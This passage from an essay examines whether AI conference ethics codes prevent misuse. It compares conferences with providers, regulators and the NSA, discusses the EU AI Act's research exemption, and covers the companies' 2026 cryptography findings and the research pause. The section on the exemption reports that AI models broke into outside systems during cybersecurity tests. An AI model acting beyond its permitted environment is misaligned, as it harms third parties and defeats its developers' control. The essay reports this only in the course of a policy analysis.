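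Conferences have the least leverage over the research with the highest stakes. A company can sell a valuable model without a conference's approval, and a company that has found a dangerous weakness may prefer not to publish at all. Students and academics depend more on conferences, but fewer of them can afford to build the most capable models. Exceptions include cheap fine-tuning and attack software, where a small team can do real damage.

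A conference can get the fundraising team to describe an application process, but it has nobody to run the process or to check two years later whether anyone still reads the applications.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Codes might also work more slowly, by changing what researchers consider normal. Prunkl and colleagues hope that repeated reflection could produce a generation of researchers who choose their topics with the consequences in mind. As an example of informal pressure, they cite a study of "emotional contagion" on social media published in *PNAS*. Criticism from the research community led the journal's editors to attach an expression of concern to the study. However, the criticism was about how the researchers had treated users, and it came after publication.

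The most direct test of whether a code affects decisions comes from software engineering. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 ethical scenarios. Explicitly telling some participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their answers compared with participants who got no such instruction. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service that there was "no significant difference" (NC State, 2018).

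The result gives reason to doubt that linking to a code on a submission form does much. It is weaker evidence against codes with consequences, because nobody could reject the participants' work or ask them to justify an answer. The participants also answered hypothetical questions, and they were software developers, not machine-learning researchers deciding whether to release a model.

The study couldn't rule out a small effect either. If half of the 168 participants received the instruction, a comparison on a single yes-or-no scenario would reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points. Combining the 11 scenarios would make the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a small effect.

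A follow-up question produced a more hopeful result. Participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics. Still, it seems plausible that a researcher would learn more from the drug-discovery study than from an instruction to consider safety. Conferences could easily test this by showing a short case to a random half of authors before they answer the question on safeguards, then comparing what the two groups release.

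### Safeguards and records

A code can most clearly prevent misuse by prompting authors to build a safeguard they wouldn't otherwise have built. This does happen, but rarely, judging by the small share of papers in which researchers report concrete measures. Some of those measures would have existed without a code. In security research, for instance, telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it was normal practice long before NeurIPS added it to its code.

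Documenting possible misuse might help even when authors change nothing in their research. Prunkl and colleagues mention the "Pacing Problem", the delay between a disruptive invention and an adequate response from regulators. If authors describe a likely misuse when they publish, officials have more time to prepare. If many authors agree about a risk, regulators could also justify a new rule more easily.

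Records can also support enforcement. If authors wrote that their model could help fraudsters and then released it without restrictions, nobody can later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

This assumes that the documents are clear. Kalluri and colleagues found that computer-vision papers often obscure the surveillance of people, for example by using "object" as a general term that includes people. An official searching for research on tracking people would miss a paper on tracking objects. Its authors might also miss the issue and answer N/A on the checklist. NeurIPS could reasonably ask authors to say plainly whether their system detects, identifies or follows people.

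### Who can reach later users

Several other bodies can affect misuse more directly than a conference can. The table compares them.

| Body | What it can change | When it can act | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | Publication, and sometimes the release | Mostly after the research | People who publish elsewhere, and all later users |
| Funder | The design of a project | Before and during the research | Teams that don't need its money |
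| Model provider | What each customer can do with a hosted model | At every request | People with a downloaded model or another provider |
| Hosting platform | Access to a file | Once someone uploads it | People who already have a copy or use another site |
| Court | What a particular person or company must do or pay | Usually after harm | Anonymous or distant offenders |
| Regulator | The sale and operation of products | Mostly once a product is on the market | Exempt research and developers beyond its reach |
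| Security agency | Research and releases at companies that cooperate | Before release | Laboratories abroad |

Model providers have the most immediate control, because anyone misusing a model has to go through them for every answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that the company would at first limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A conference can only ask authors to restrict access in this way. The company also decides whom to trust, with little say from outsiders.

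Hosting platforms can remove a file or require people to apply for access, but copies can quickly turn up elsewhere, as happened with Microsoft's face dataset. Only courts can impose penalties such as prison for fraud, but they need a defendant they can identify and reach, and by the time they have one, the victims have usually lost their money.

Funders can act before research begins, but Prunkl and colleagues note that grant criteria tend to focus on public benefit and societal needs, which gives applicants little reason to volunteer a risk. A funder that wanted to prevent misuse would have to ask about it separately, as Stanford's does.

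Governments can also intervene without a published rule. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. This arrangement is far more powerful than any conference code, but researchers can't read it, argue about it or see when it changes, as they can with the NeurIPS code, if they don't know it exists.

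### The EU's research exemption

How early a regulator can act depends partly on whether the law covers research. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The fundraising team could therefore run its experiments without worrying much about the Act, but a campaign that later used the model couldn't rely on the team's exemption.

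This became disputed after AI companies' models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The Next Web reported that October that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such tests beyond the Act's reach. Their argument is reasonable, because the companies meant to run the tests in isolation, and the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a developer deliberately gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation.

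But the models entered real systems, whatever the companies intended. An exemption that depends on intention would also favour a developer who never checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet. The exemption for testing ends when a model goes on the market, so developers would find it harder to claim for a test on a model that customers were already using.

A narrow reading of the AI Act's exemption could expose a university to product regulation because an experiment went wrong, while a broad reading would leave the most capable unreleased models outside the Act at the stage when their developers understand them least. The exemption is only from the Act, so laws on hacking, privacy and damages still apply. A company whose model deletes a stranger's records may therefore be legally responsible even if it is exempt.

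The NeurIPS code has no exemption for research, so it covers the period before release, which the Act largely leaves unregulated. Sceptics tend to overlook this use of conference codes. The coverage is weak and limited to submitted work, but in many universities no other written rule addresses later misuse at that stage.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a release decision with much higher stakes than most conference papers involve. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

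The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the finding, and its chief technical officer called it new and valid (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

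Both companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures affect what the companies release and who can use it, so they meet the test for reducing misuse. In their joint statement, the companies cite best practice in cryptography and the government's advice, and nothing in it suggests that a conference code played any part in these measures.

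In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks didn't affect any system in production use, so publishing them gave other researchers something to study and was of little use to criminals. The later findings, which were kept secret, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions help to explain the difference. Organisations can counter the weaknesses by switching to the new standards, but they can't all do it quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusually good engineers and plenty of warning, expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Until organisations have switched, details of the weaknesses would help attackers more than defenders.

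However, two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and secrecy may not last. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, not this particular result, but if they are even roughly right, secrecy will work for only a few months, and the migration will take longer than that. The companies' secrecy makes sense as a way to give defenders a head start, but not as a permanent solution.

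The secrecy also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't say which encryption the findings affect and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he thinks NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

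### Whether to slow the research

Withholding a result is different from not looking for it. According to Reuters's sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

The NSA is also considering rules that might require government security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

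Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts the case for secrecy but not for slowing or pausing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential, particularly when defenders need time. But people trust an encryption method because it has survived years of attempts to break it, so if researchers stop trying, everyone else loses the means of learning which methods are unsafe. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

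Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Soghoian, an independent security expert, reached a similar conclusion, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The American government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

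The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress. If they are right, each new finding is worth stealing even if nobody publishes it, which weakens Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also defended the government's right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

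The choice depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal a finding or to make it independently. If theft is the main danger, a short pause while the companies improve their security is sensible. If rivals are close to making the same discoveries, a pause mostly keeps defenders from learning about them, and one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but a long pause looks hard to justify given how quickly two companies made the discoveries separately. Better security and restricting access to a few people would address theft without stopping the work.

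The proposed rules would also affect people outside the companies. Many of the industry's experts are foreign, and one source warned that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so a first look would give it an advantage that researchers in other countries have good reason to resent.

A university researcher who used a public model to find a similar weakness would have a harder time handling it than the companies did. The NeurIPS clause on disclosing security flaws depends on the flawed system having an owner, and nobody owns a piece of mathematics. Submitting the paper would reveal the method to several reviewers, and ICLR makes submissions public. Waiting might let another team publish first and take the credit. Conferences could help by naming a standards body to contact and by letting authors register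 the date of a discovery without revealing its contents, so that they could delay publication without losing credit.
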